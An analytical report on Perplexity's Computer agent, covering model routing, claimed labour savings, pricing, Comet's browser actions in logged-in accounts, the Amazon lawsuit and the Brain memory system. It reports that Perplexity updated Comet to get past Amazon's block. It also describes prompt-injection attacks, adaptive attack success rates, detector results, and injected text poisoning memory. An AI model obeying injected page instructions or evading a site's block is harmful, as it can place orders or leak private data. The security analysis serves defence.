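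In an April talk, *The Computer, Reinvented*, Perplexity's deputy chief technology officer described models as converging in overall intelligence while diverging in performance on particular tasks (Ma, 2026). If the models are close in general ability, the benefit of switching between them depends on how large the remaining differences are and how well the system predicts them.

A fair comparison of one strong model with a mixed team would give both the same tasks, tools and budget. The budget matters because a team of agents usually costs more, and the same money could buy a single model longer reasoning or a second attempt. Perplexity has published scores for individual models, but its release notes contain no such comparison for Computer. Several other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question.

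Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which one model built a computer game twice from the same request. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller system with several agents, it took six hours, cost $200 and produced a working one. The second result is clearly better, but it cost 22 times as much, and the single agent didn't get an equal budget to fix its game. Both versions also used the same model, so the case can't show that mixing models helps.

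The same paper has better evidence that the harness matters. On 169 programming tasks, one set of changes to the software around a model raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. On another test, which had only 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task with one harness and six with another. These results support Srinivas's remark to Goldman that "the orchestration is the product", if orchestration means the whole harness. They don't support the claim that the harness needs models from several companies.

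*cua-speedrun* offers the strongest support for choosing models by task. It compared 54 agent configurations on OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents perform by operating a desktop computer, and 19 on the newer OSWorld2. No family of models was best on both, and the preferred agent depended on the time and money available. But a router has to predict which agent will do best, whereas a benchmark compares agents after they have all tried the tasks. If the router's predictions are often wrong, the customer would be better off with one consistently good model. On OSWorld2, the fastest agent at every level of performance on the trade-off curve used GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who cared about speed on such tasks would not need a router.

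The effort setting can matter as much as the model. For one agent on OSWorld, raising reasoning from low to medium increased the average time from 127 to 250 seconds and roughly doubled the cost, but the score stayed at 91.6%. On OSWorld2, a higher setting raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 7.8 points and took only 10% more time. Effort Mode is therefore a sensible feature, but the makers of individual models can offer the same control.

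Price differences give Perplexity a more practical reason to have access to many models, even if each task uses only one. On WANDR, the company's own benchmark of large data-collection tasks, Grok 4.6 matched Claude Fable 5's score at $7.58 per task, compared with $20.30 for Claude Fable 5. A service with both models can save its customers a lot of money by using the cheaper one where it is good enough.

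Perplexity's search technology also seems valuable on its own. OpenRouter (2026) tested four search providers on a benchmark of 200 wide searches, holding the model fixed. As of August, the leading entry combined Perplexity's search with a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 84.0% for accuracy on individual items.

Perplexity therefore has a good case for offering several models and building a strong harness. It also claims that several models working together on a task beat the best single model with the same tools and budget, but this has not yet been tested directly.

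### The estimate of 3.25 years of work

In March 2026 Perplexity said it had studied more than 16,000 queries from its own teams and found that Computer saved $1.6 million in labour costs and performed 3.25 years of work in four weeks. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks* reported that the company measured the queries against benchmarks used by institutions including McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group.

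In its announcement, Perplexity did not say which benchmarks it used or how it matched its queries to them. The baseline appears to be a person doing the same work without Computer. It is unclear whether that person had other AI tools, or whether the company subtracted the time its staff spent writing requests and correcting results.

As a rough check, the two totals come to about $100 per query. If a year of work means 52 weeks of 40 hours, they also imply a labour cost of about $237 an hour, which is high even for a technology company. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, calculated around $250 and doubted it. The rate falls to a believable $56 if Perplexity counted every hour of the calendar year, but then "3.25 years of work" would equal about 14 years of an ordinary full-time job, and the company would have understated its result.

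The same reader, who had taken part in similar exercises, suspected that staff had estimated how long each small step normally takes them. People tend to guess slightly too high, and the errors add up over many steps. Another reader objected that a company can't use three years' worth of slide decks in a month, because the events the decks describe still happen at the usual speed. If Computer made a report that the company wouldn't have paid a person to write, the report may still be useful, but it didn't save any wages.

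The study that Yang summarised, by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), is more careful. It compares Computer with Perplexity's ordinary search product, using 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user gave both products almost the same opening request. The researchers estimate that Computer cut the average time per task from 269 minutes to 36 and the cost by 94%.

Computer's average running time of 26 minutes comes from usage records. The remaining 10 minutes match the study's assumption about how long a person spends supervising. The 269 minutes are also an estimate of how long a person with Perplexity's search would take to do the other steps by hand. Yang reports that the time saving would disappear only if supervision took 24 times as long as assumed, or about four hours. That is reassuring if the 269 minutes are roughly right, but a person working by hand might skip many of the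 steps that an agent performs because they take it little time.

PPC Land (2026) points out that three of the paper's four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competing product. It also questions the finding that users were dissatisfied with Computer 55% less often. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, such as a correction or a repeated request, so an error the user didn't notice counted as a success. Because the study compares an agent with a search product, it can't show whether the agent benefits from having 20 models.

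Independent evidence supports the speed gains but is less favourable about quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which PPC Land describes as a comparison of 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, found that agents finished 88.3% to 96.6% faster than people and cost at least 90% less, but produced worse work, some of which contained invented data. Workers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process became 24.3% more efficient, while those who let it automate the work became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and fix the output. The study tested agents from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but Perplexity's own study relied on an assumption about checking.

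### What customers pay for

At launch, Computer was available only with the $200-a-month Max plan, which included 10,000 credits, the unit in which Perplexity charges for cloud work. Pro subscribers got access in March. *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (Asplund, 2026), an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra, lists Pro at $20 a month and Enterprise Max at $325 per user, with 15,000 credits. Customers who use up their credits can buy more, so their total cost may exceed the subscription price. While a task is running, a counter shows how many credits it has used.

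The cost is harder to know in advance. In May, Build Fast with AI complained that Perplexity had published no clear table of credits for each type of task, which made budgeting frustrating for heavy users. Independent figures for whole tasks are also scarce. Dmitry Shevelenko, the company's head of business, told VentureBeat that a text briefing used roughly 15 cents of computing and would have taken a chief of staff five hours. The 15 cents is the company's estimate of its own cost, and customers may pay more.

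At the rates in the WANDR results, $200 would pay for about 26 tasks with Grok 4.6 but fewer than ten with Claude Fable 5. Perplexity's credit charges may differ, and WANDR tasks are unusually large. A shop owner who wants one price comparison a week will probably use far fewer credits, while somebody who regularly gives Computer large research projects could run out within days.

The Next Web, citing Axios, described the main commercial objection, which is that customers could go directly to the model makers OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All three also sell agents. Perplexity answers that customers pay for the system that selects and coordinates the models, along with its search, connectors and sandbox. A person whose work mixes research, spreadsheets, images and email might otherwise need several subscriptions and would have to move results between them by hand.

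The evidence on harnesses supports part of this answer, since the same model can perform very differently in different software. But the model makers build harnesses too, and Gertler and colleagues mention that companies train models to work with particular harnesses. Claude may therefore work better in Anthropic's own software than in Perplexity's. Somebody who mainly writes code is probably better off paying the maker directly. The shop owner, who needs a bit of everything and doesn't want to follow which model is best this month, has more reason to pay Perplexity.

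Asplund estimates that Perplexity's annualised revenue grew by 50% in March 2026 and reached $500 million in April, but warns that the company's earlier leads, such as in search with citations, typically lasted only six to twelve months before the large AI companies caught up.

Those companies are also Perplexity's suppliers, and VentureBeat noted that any of them could raise its prices or restrict access. Srinivas told Goldman that this didn't worry him, because competition among model makers was stronger than ever and Perplexity would adapt. Perplexity switched its default orchestrator from Claude to GPT in May, which shows that it can replace a supplier's model at the centre of the product. Replacing one would be harder if several suppliers chose at the same time to sell their own agents instead.

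## How Comet works on websites and in the user's accounts

When a supplier's trade site requires a login and has no connector, Personal Computer uses the site through Comet, much as the shop owner would. The browser runs on the Mac and keeps the owner logged in, while the model that decides where to click runs on Perplexity's servers.

### From a web page to a click

An agent can receive a web page in several forms. HTML, the code that makes up the page, contains almost everything, including text that visitors don't see. Software can reduce the HTML to Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. The accessibility tree, which browsers prepare for screen readers, lists the buttons, headings and input fields with their labels. A screenshot preserves the layout, charts and pictures, but the agent has to recognise the words and buttons in it.

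The form in which a model receives a page can matter a lot. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of office tasks in a browser, once with only the accessibility tree and once with screenshots as well. Its work passed 13.6% of the checks with the tree alone and 39.1% with both. GPT-5.5 improved less, from 38.0% to 46.7%.

The clearest public description of how Comet works comes from a lawsuit. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, summarises the judges as saying that the Comet Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. In its appeal brief, Perplexity adds that the Assistant may send a snapshot of the HTML instead. Perplexity also says in the brief that the Assistant encrypts what it sends and that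 screenshots are deleted from its servers within 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

On the supplier's site, the model on the server might find the search box in a screenshot and send back an instruction to type a product name. Comet types it, and the Assistant captures the changed page so the model can check whether the right product has appeared. If a cookie banner covers the results, the next instruction is to close it. This continues until the model decides that it has the price or can't get it. Each round sends Perplexity whatever the captured page contains, so the trade prices leave the Mac, and so may the owner's order history if it is on the same page.

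Agents often struggle to tell whether an action worked. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several browser agents on tasks that span multiple websites. The agents scored 9.2% on recognizing whether part of a page was open or closed, and zero on reading exact values from charts and tables. An agent that doesn't notice that a menu has opened may click again and close it.

It is less clear how Personal Computer hands a task to Comet. Presumably the orchestrator gives the Assistant a goal, such as finding the trade prices of ten products, and the Assistant works out the individual clicks. The orchestrator could then combine the results with the price list on the Mac.

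### What a login gives the agent

When the owner logs in to the supplier's site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the owner's. An agent in the same browser can therefore look up prices, place an order, change the delivery address or read old invoices. Some sites ask for the password again before a payment or a change to the account, which limits the agent somewhat.

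A connector usually gives the agent less access than Comet does. The service can identify requests from Perplexity and limit them to certain actions, such as reading a calendar without changing it. The user can also withdraw the permission without logging out of the browser. With a connector that can only read email, the agent can find a supplier's latest offer in Gmail but can't delete the message. If it opens Gmail through Comet instead, it has access to all the site's controls, including the delete button, and any restriction has to come from Perplexity's software. Some connectors still give broad access, since one that can send email can usually send it to anybody.

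Perplexity said in November 2025 that users' credentials stay on their own machines and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This protects users' passwords if somebody breaks into Perplexity's systems, but it does little to prevent misuse of an open session, which works without the password.

A cautious owner could ask the supplier for a second account that can view prices but not place orders, and use that one in Comet. Gill and colleagues similarly recommend creating a new Google account for running their tests, which give an agent access to the account.

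### How often Comet finishes a task

Xu and colleagues built 420 tasks from 108 real websites and tested the agents on 198 of them. One task was to choose a laptop by filtering on price and specifications, comparing stock at several shops, reading the negative reviews and watching video reviews. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of requirements. A task counted as fully completed only if the answer met every requirement, while partial completion gave credit for meeting some. For the human comparison, twelve computer science graduate students had up to an hour per task.

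| Agent | Fully completed | Partial completion | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% | 6.5 minutes |
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% | 5.3 minutes |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% | 22.1 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in open-source software | 5.0% | 21.0% | 29.9 minutes |
| People | 10.0% | 35.0% | 16.3 minutes |

The differences in full completion are small. On 198 tasks, 6% is about 12 tasks, 8% about 16 and 10% about 20. Comet leads by much more in partial completion, where it also scores higher than the humans. People usually failed because they missed one requirement in a long task, not because they couldn't do a step, so the low human score mainly reflects strict marking. Xu and colleagues use that score to show how hard the tasks are and warn against treating it as a direct comparison.

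They suggest that Comet gets the intermediate steps right but fails to turn them into a complete final answer, partly because its output was so long, averaging about 104,000 tokens (pieces of words) compared with 3,000 to 8,000 for most other agents. But the table column that gives these figures also lists 71,000 tokens for people who spent 16 minutes on a task. Nobody can type that much in that time, so the column must include something other than the written answer, and it is weak evidence about why Comet failed.

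The version of Comet tested is also uncertain. The paper labels it "Gemini 3.1 Pro" and dates the tests of commercial agents to November and December 2025. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is from February 2026, so either the label or the date is probably wrong. Several of the researchers worked or interned at FellouAI, which makes one of Comet's competitors in the test. Fellou did slightly better than Comet on full completion and much worse on partial completion, so the results don't obviously favour Fellou.

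CAP's main limitation for Personal Computer is that it leaves out websites that require a login. It also excludes purchases, sending email and tasks that need private account data. It therefore measures how well Comet reads and operates public pages, which is only part of what the shop owner needs.

The KNOWS benchmark, which Gill and colleagues released in September 2026, more closely resembles office work in a user's account. Agents had to research a topic on the live web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's online office programs. Each of the 110 tasks had instructions of about 200 words, and the researchers estimated that a person would need more than two hours to complete one. They tested Comet with Claude Opus 4.7.

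Comet was the best of the agents tested and the only one to complete any task fully. It completed 3 of the 110 tasks (2.7%). All three were among the 25 document tasks (12%), and it completed none of the 45 spreadsheet tasks or 40 slide deck tasks. Its work passed 64.7% of the individual checks, compared with 40.6% for OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks, but the researchers still considered it practically unusable because the layout was so messy. Comet did best on checks that required an exact value to match (83.2%) and worse on checks of layout (65.2%).

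Opus 4.7 also did much better in Comet than in open-source browser software, where its work passed 39.1% of the checks. This is good evidence for Perplexity's claim that the software around a model matters, although the comparison may favour Comet a little. The researchers tested their scoring scripts on Comet's work and fixed the errors they found, so they could more easily have missed errors that affected only other agents. The final scripts agreed with an expert on 82% of sampled decisions. With about 25 checks per task, a few wrong decisions could make a good document fail.

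Newer models have come out since these tests, so Comet may now do better. Both benchmarks also use long tasks on purpose, so looking up one trade price should succeed far more often than 2.7% or 6% of the time, but neither benchmark measures how much more often. For a 40-row price comparison, the results suggest the owner should expect a useful draft with some mistakes.

### Why prompt injection is worse in a logged-in browser

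Someone can write a web page to mislead an agent. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one body of text, so it can mistake something in the page for part of the request. This makes prompt injection possible. Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages helps but doesn't solve the problem, because models don't reliably separate the page's contents from the user's request.

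An agent that follows an injected instruction may give the user a wrong answer, and if it is logged in to the shop owner's accounts, it could also place an order or send private prices to a stranger. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading the user's data on another, but an agent that works on both sites can accidentally bypass this separation by reading something on one and writing it on the other. A harmful comment on a public forum could then affect what the agent does in the owner's email.

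Perplexity has studied the problem with researchers from Purdue and Rutgers universities. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 pairs of web pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and the same page without it. The pairing matters because a detector trained on unrelated pages might learn to associate attacks with certain topics or layouts. Most earlier collections used injections that researchers had made up, but 32,187 of those in BrowseSafe++ come from real websites that a "deployed browser agent", presumably Comet, read between September 2025 and September 2026.

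The researchers collected the pages using the agent's existing defences, an AI classifier and 25 text patterns. The classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and a sample of pages that matched the patterns brought the total to 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three strong models check each page for an injection, and this check confirmed 58,036. Even if all of those came from the classifier, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would have been false by this standard, though the three models may have missed some real attacks. A sensitive filter is reasonable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but people will soon ignore it if it interrupts them each time.

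The collection also poses a privacy risk, because Perplexity used pages that its customers' agent had visited, which could include private ones. To reduce that risk, the researchers masked personal details and had a model replace names, addresses and brands. People inspected about 10% of the rewritten pages. The 30-day limit in the appeal brief applies to screenshots, and it is unclear how long Perplexity keeps the text of a page that its filter has flagged.

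### How well detectors find the attacks

The researchers tested 16 models as detectors on 18,350 pages, half of them with an injection. They also trained two small detectors of their own, called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. The shares of attacks caught in this table follow from the accuracy and false-alarm rates in the paper:

| Detector and page form | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
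|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5, HTML | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, screenshot | 83% | 28.1% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it trained on other pages from the same collection, while the general models had only a written instruction. Its performance is still impressive for such a small model. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 or more for the frontier models, which makes it realistic to check every page an agent reads.

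Half of the test pages contained an attack, a far higher share than a normal user would see. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, BrowseSafe-Guard's best setting would produce about 14 false alarms for each real attack. GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate would produce about 150.

The format in which a detector receives a page also affects which attacks it finds. Attacks were harder to detect in Markdown, particularly those that try to persuade the agent indirectly, even though Markdown kept the full text of the injection. GPT-OSS, a small model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when the researchers counted an alarm in any of three formats. Comet may send either screenshots or HTML, so a detector that works well on only one would miss some attacks in the other.

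A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. A separate detector that blocks the page before the agent reads it is therefore safer than relying on the agent's judgment.

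### Fixed and adapted attacks

A test with fixed attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is, because real attackers can change their approach after a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore let an automated attacker revise each injection in response to the target's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks:

| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded within 64 attempts | Succeeded when the goal was to change data |
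|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The last column, which also counts adapted attacks, matters most for logged-in accounts because it covers attacks that aim to alter something, such as a file or a message, and not just the agent's answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted these attacks much better than attacks on their answers, but 7.9% is still high if the change is an order placed in the owner's name.

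The attacker had many attempts and received feedback on each, so these figures are not the chance that one malicious page will succeed against one user. However, a determined attacker can practise before trying a real victim. The test also ran the models in an isolated environment without all of Comet's protections, so Comet may do better. The clearest result is the difference between the first two columns, where a model that resisted 99.5% of fixed attacks failed on almost two-thirds of the tasks once the attacks could adapt.

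### Perplexity's defences and fixes

Perplexity's known defences against injection are the classifier and text patterns already in its browser agent, and the approvals for sensitive actions. It could add the new detectors. Approvals help only if the user notices that a request doesn't belong to the task, and the experiments on approval requests suggest that people often don't.

In August 2025, researchers at LayerX Security told Perplexity about CometJacking, their name for a flaw in Comet that could expose personal data. According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. Perplexity later told *Time* that it had found the issue independently and fixed it. Both accounts may be true, but together they suggest that Perplexity did not recognise the report's importance when it arrived.

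BrowseSafe++ is a serious contribution, partly because it reports results that make the whole approach look vulnerable. But it comes mostly from Perplexity, which sells the agent, and it evaluates models instead of the finished product. Customers would learn more from an outside test of Comet with its filters and approvals switched on, against attackers who can adapt to them.

### Amazon's objection to Comet

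The owner of an account may accept these risks, but the website may not want the agent there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of its customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop. Amazon sued in November.

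Amazon argues that a company whose AI agent shops in its store for customers should identify the agent and accept a refusal. It compares such agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal openly with the restaurants they take orders for. Perplexity answers that customers may choose their own tools and that Amazon mainly wants to keep showing them advertisements. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it offers its own AI shopping tools.

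The disagreement about disclosure is partly about control. If Comet identified itself on every visit, Amazon could easily block it, so a rule requiring disclosure would in practice let each website decide whether its customers may use an agent. That seems fair when the site is harmed by an agent's mistakes, but less fair when it blocks a harmless price comparison to protect its advertising.

The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet opens a customer's account. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, prohibits unauthorised access, and California has a similar law. In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She barred Comet's agent from Amazon, but the Ninth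 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect.

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. It reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and the law applies to persons, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Rijo explains that the technical design mattered because Comet requests Amazon's pages from the user's machine, like any other browser. In the court's view, exchanging screenshots and instructions with Perplexity's servers does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief with others in the case, called the decision right both legally and technically.

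The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, according to Retail Insight Network, which could matter for Perplexity Computer and Teammates. These products also have browsers that run on remote computers instead of the user's Mac. If one of those browsers logs in to Amazon, the request comes from a machine that Perplexity provides, and Amazon would have a stronger argument that Perplexity is the one accessing its site. Running Comet on the Mac therefore gives Perplexity a legal advantage as well as access to the user's sessions.

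Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The August decision depended on the description of how Comet and Perplexity's servers divide the work, so evidence that the description was wrong could reopen the question.

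The case is back in the district court, which does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint as of early December 2026. With the March order gone, users can still send Comet to Amazon, but they may be breaking Amazon's rules. When Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, it told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions of use they had accepted. The appeals court's reasoning makes this more awkward for customers, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Before sending Comet to the supplier's trade site, the shop owner should check whether the supplier allows it, since losing that account could do far more harm than spending an hour copying prices by hand.

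## How the system remembers past work

Suppose the shop owner learns that the supplier forbids agents like Comet, so the owner tells Personal Computer to stay off the trade site. For the rest of the task, the text the model receives includes this instruction. The following Monday, the model receives the instruction only if software has saved it and supplies it again.

### Why a model starts from nothing

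Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Each time an agent calls the model, the surrounding software therefore has to send everything the model needs, including the earlier messages that make a chat seem continuous.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent with memory as a model, a store M, a retrieval function R and a write function W. When the agent makes a new observation *o*, the software retrieves related material, R(*o*, M). The model then chooses an action *a* using its standing instructions, the retrieved material and the recent history. The software can then add the observation, the action and its result *r* to the store by replacing M with W(M, (*o*, *a*, *r*)).

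The model stays the same throughout, so if the second Monday's report is better than the first, the improvement has to come from what the software wrote to the store and what it retrieved. The software can fail to save a correction, or save it and not find it again.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of material that a store can hold: raw records of what happened, judgments drawn from those records, and procedures such as skills and workflows. For the shop owner, these might be a log of a visit to a website, the conclusion that the site's prices are often out of date, and a routine for preparing the report.

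### What Computer remembered at launch

Perplexity already had a feature called Memory, which saves preferences and other details that users share and can draw on their past searches. When Computer came out in February 2026, Perplexity made Memory's recall more accurate, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases Brain Memory System for Perplexity Computer* (2026).

memU, which sells a competing memory product, complained that Computer carried no lessons from one task to the next, so a twentieth marketing campaign ran without any knowledge of the previous nineteen. It also said that users had to repeat their preferences every time, which is harder to reconcile with Memory. But the complaint about lessons seems fair, since Perplexity later launched a product to fill that gap.

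### How Brain turns sessions into notes

Perplexity released Brain, its memory system, as a research preview on 18 June 2026. According to gmagazine, which reprinted MarkTechPost's launch article, Perplexity says Brain differs from older memory features because it records the agent's work instead of the user's tastes. The distinction is not strict. *Understanding Perplexity AI's New Memory System, Brain* (Miller, 2026) includes the user's preferences among Brain's contents, and a record of someone's projects and contacts also reveals a lot about that person.

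While Computer works, Brain adds to a *context graph*, a network of linked records of what Computer did, which sources were useful and which weren't, and what the user corrected. One record might connect a price report to the websites it drew on and to the user's complaint about one of them.

Periodically, for example overnight, Brain reviews the graph, connector results and changes in source documents, then updates an "LLM wiki", a set of linked pages that a language model can read. Jones (2026), in *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory*, credits this pattern to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to *WFM* (2026), a graph's short entries give a model too little to work with, whereas a wiki keeps the links and adds fuller text. For example, a graph might connect "price report" to "comparison site", and a wiki page can also explain why the owner rejected that site.

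Brain sorts its entries into Concepts, Entities and Workstreams, and links each one to the session, file or other source it came from. When a new task starts, the system loads the wiki into the agent's sandbox, but the model doesn't have to read all of it. In an August post that traeai (2026) reproduces, Perplexity says agents can explore the history on demand and check claims against the underlying evidence.

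An experimental agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) also stores its memory in readable files, but after each reset the software gives the model all of the agent's general knowledge and a one-line summary of each past event. The model therefore has at least a list of which records exist. Perplexity may include a similar index, but it doesn't mention one in its post.

### A weekly report with one correction

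Suppose the shop owner asks for a report on competitors' prices every Monday. In the first report, the agent takes one competitor's prices from a comparison site. The owner notices that they are two weeks old and tells the agent to use the competitor's own site. Brain might then handle the correction as follows, though the wording of the entries is invented:

| Time | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|
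| Monday | Store | "Used comparison site for competitor B. Owner replaced it with B's own site." Links to the session and the finished report |
| Monday night | Condense | On the page "Weekly price report": "Take B's prices from B's own site. The comparison site was two weeks out of date." Link to the session |
| Next Monday | Retrieve | The agent opens the page before it searches and goes straight to B's site |

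The second report should need fewer searches and no repeated correction, which is how Perplexity expects Brain to save money. The overnight schedule suits a weekly report, but if the owner starts another report in a new session on Monday afternoon, the correction may not be in the wiki yet.

The gmagazine article includes a short program that imitates this loop. On day 1 it prints "needs review", then it logs a correction and runs the overnight step, and on day 2 it prints "correct". But the program labels any task with a stored lesson as correct, even if the lesson is wrong. In real use, if the owner misread the date on the comparison site, Brain would pass on the wrong instruction just as it would a right one.

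### What Perplexity measured

Perplexity has published two sets of results for Brain, the second of them in another August post on traeai:

| Measure | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 25% higher | 9.3 points higher |
| Recall | 16% higher | 8.9 points higher |
| Currentness | Not reported | 8.0 points higher |
| Cost | 13% lower per task | 15% fewer tokens |

Perplexity's June post, which TestingCatalog quotes, applies all three of that month's figures to tasks that require past context. The article on gmagazine ties the correctness figure to tasks that Computer has seen before and the cost figure to tasks that need historical context. It gives no separate condition for the recall figure. These groups of tasks overlap but aren't the same, since a complaint to a supplier about an old order needs past context even if Computer has never written one. In either case, the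 figures don't describe the average effect on everything a customer does.

The June post also does not specify whether the correctness and recall gains are relative or in percentage points. If Computer answered 50% of the questions correctly without Brain, a relative gain of 25% would raise that to 62.5%, while a 25-point gain would raise it to 75%. Neither the post nor the coverage gives the baseline or the number of tasks.

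The August figures are in percentage points. A rise from about 37% to 46.5% would be both 9.3 points and 25%, so the two correctness results could agree if the June figure was relative. If the June figure was in points, the August gain was less than half as large. But the tests may have used different tasks, and the August post doesn't make clear whether the baseline was a system without memory or the June version of Brain. It also doesn't define "currentness", which presumably means that answers reflect the latest information.

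Perplexity ran all of these tests itself. The results are plausible for repeated work, since an agent that already knows which source to use should make fewer mistakes. They are much weaker evidence of how much a particular customer will benefit.

### When the overnight work pays for itself

Condensing the day's work also requires a model, so Brain uses tokens at night to save tokens later, which Perplexity describes as an investment. If one night's condensing costs as much as one ordinary task, and each later task costs 13% less, the savings cover that cost after eight tasks (1 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 7.7). If condensing costs only a quarter as much as a task, two tasks are enough.

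A user who runs only the Monday report could easily lose money. If Brain's nightly update cost as much as one task, the user would need about 54 tasks a week that benefit from memory to break even. The real cost is probably much lower on quiet nights, because Brain updates the wiki incrementally and would have little to add.

It is unclear whether the 13% already reflects the overnight work, or whether customers pay for that work in credits. Many would probably pay slightly more for better answers. If the report has the right prices the first time, the owner also doesn't have to spend time finding and explaining a mistake.

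### Whether the lesson reaches the model

A saved correction helps only if the model receives it at the right moment. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested this with coding agents. Agents with tools for searching their memory hardly ever used them, even though the memory contained useful facts. When the software supplied the same facts automatically at the relevant moment, they arrived every time and did not make the agents' work less correct. The difference in delivery was extreme, though the paper describes its evaluation as small.

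Brain's wiki reaches the sandbox automatically, but if the agent has to decide to open a page, it may not read the owner's correction there. Perplexity could reduce this risk by putting the main lessons for a recurring task in the prompt, and it may already do so.

In the same paper, researchers planted ten facts in a long session and let the software repeatedly summarise the conversation to save space. The first summary lost all ten, but a separate store still supplied every one of them through 138 rounds of summarising. An agent without such a store began searching old transcripts on the disk to recover what it had lost.

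Computer also summarises long conversations, and Deutscher reports that Portable Computer does so to keep prompts below 100,000 tokens. Its local model can accept 256,000, but Perplexity found that it struggles with prompts above 100,000. A separate memory like Brain could preserve details that these summaries lose. Brain's pages are also condensed, but they link to the original sessions, so if a page omits the reason for a correction, the agent can still find it in the session.

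### When a memory is out of date

Stored facts also become outdated. *Research Papers & Technical White Papers on Agent Memory*, a reading list, summarises earlier research which found that retrieval systems perform worst on the timing of events and on facts that have changed. Suppose competitor B stops updating its own site and moves its sales to an online marketplace. The wiki still contains the instruction to use B's site, so the correction that fixed the first report now makes every later one wrong. This could get worse if Brain treats each finished report as further evidence that the source is good.

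Brain looks for changes in source documents. This should help when the owner edits a price list in a connected account, but a competitor's website may change without Brain receiving any signal. The links between entries and their sources help the owner trace a false memory, though they show only where an entry came from, not whether the source can be trusted. For example, a prompt injection on a web page could influence many later tasks if its text got into the wiki.

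Two of the papers suggest partial remedies. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* treats forgetting as part of memory, meaning that old entries should lose influence. The starting instructions in *Is this machine playing?* tell the agent that if a problem keeps coming back, the memory itself may need fixing. For the price report, an expiry date on the note about competitor B might be enough, since the agent would then have to recheck the source every month or so.

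Memory may also work better for some tasks than for others. Microsoft's *From raw interaction to reusable knowledge* says most memory systems suit one job and rarely transfer to another without significant redesign. Microsoft's own system, PlugMem, turns past interactions into a graph of knowledge. The researchers tested it on long conversations, facts spread across Wikipedia articles and decisions made while browsing. Computer does all three kinds of work, so a good average score for Brain could hide poor results in one of them.

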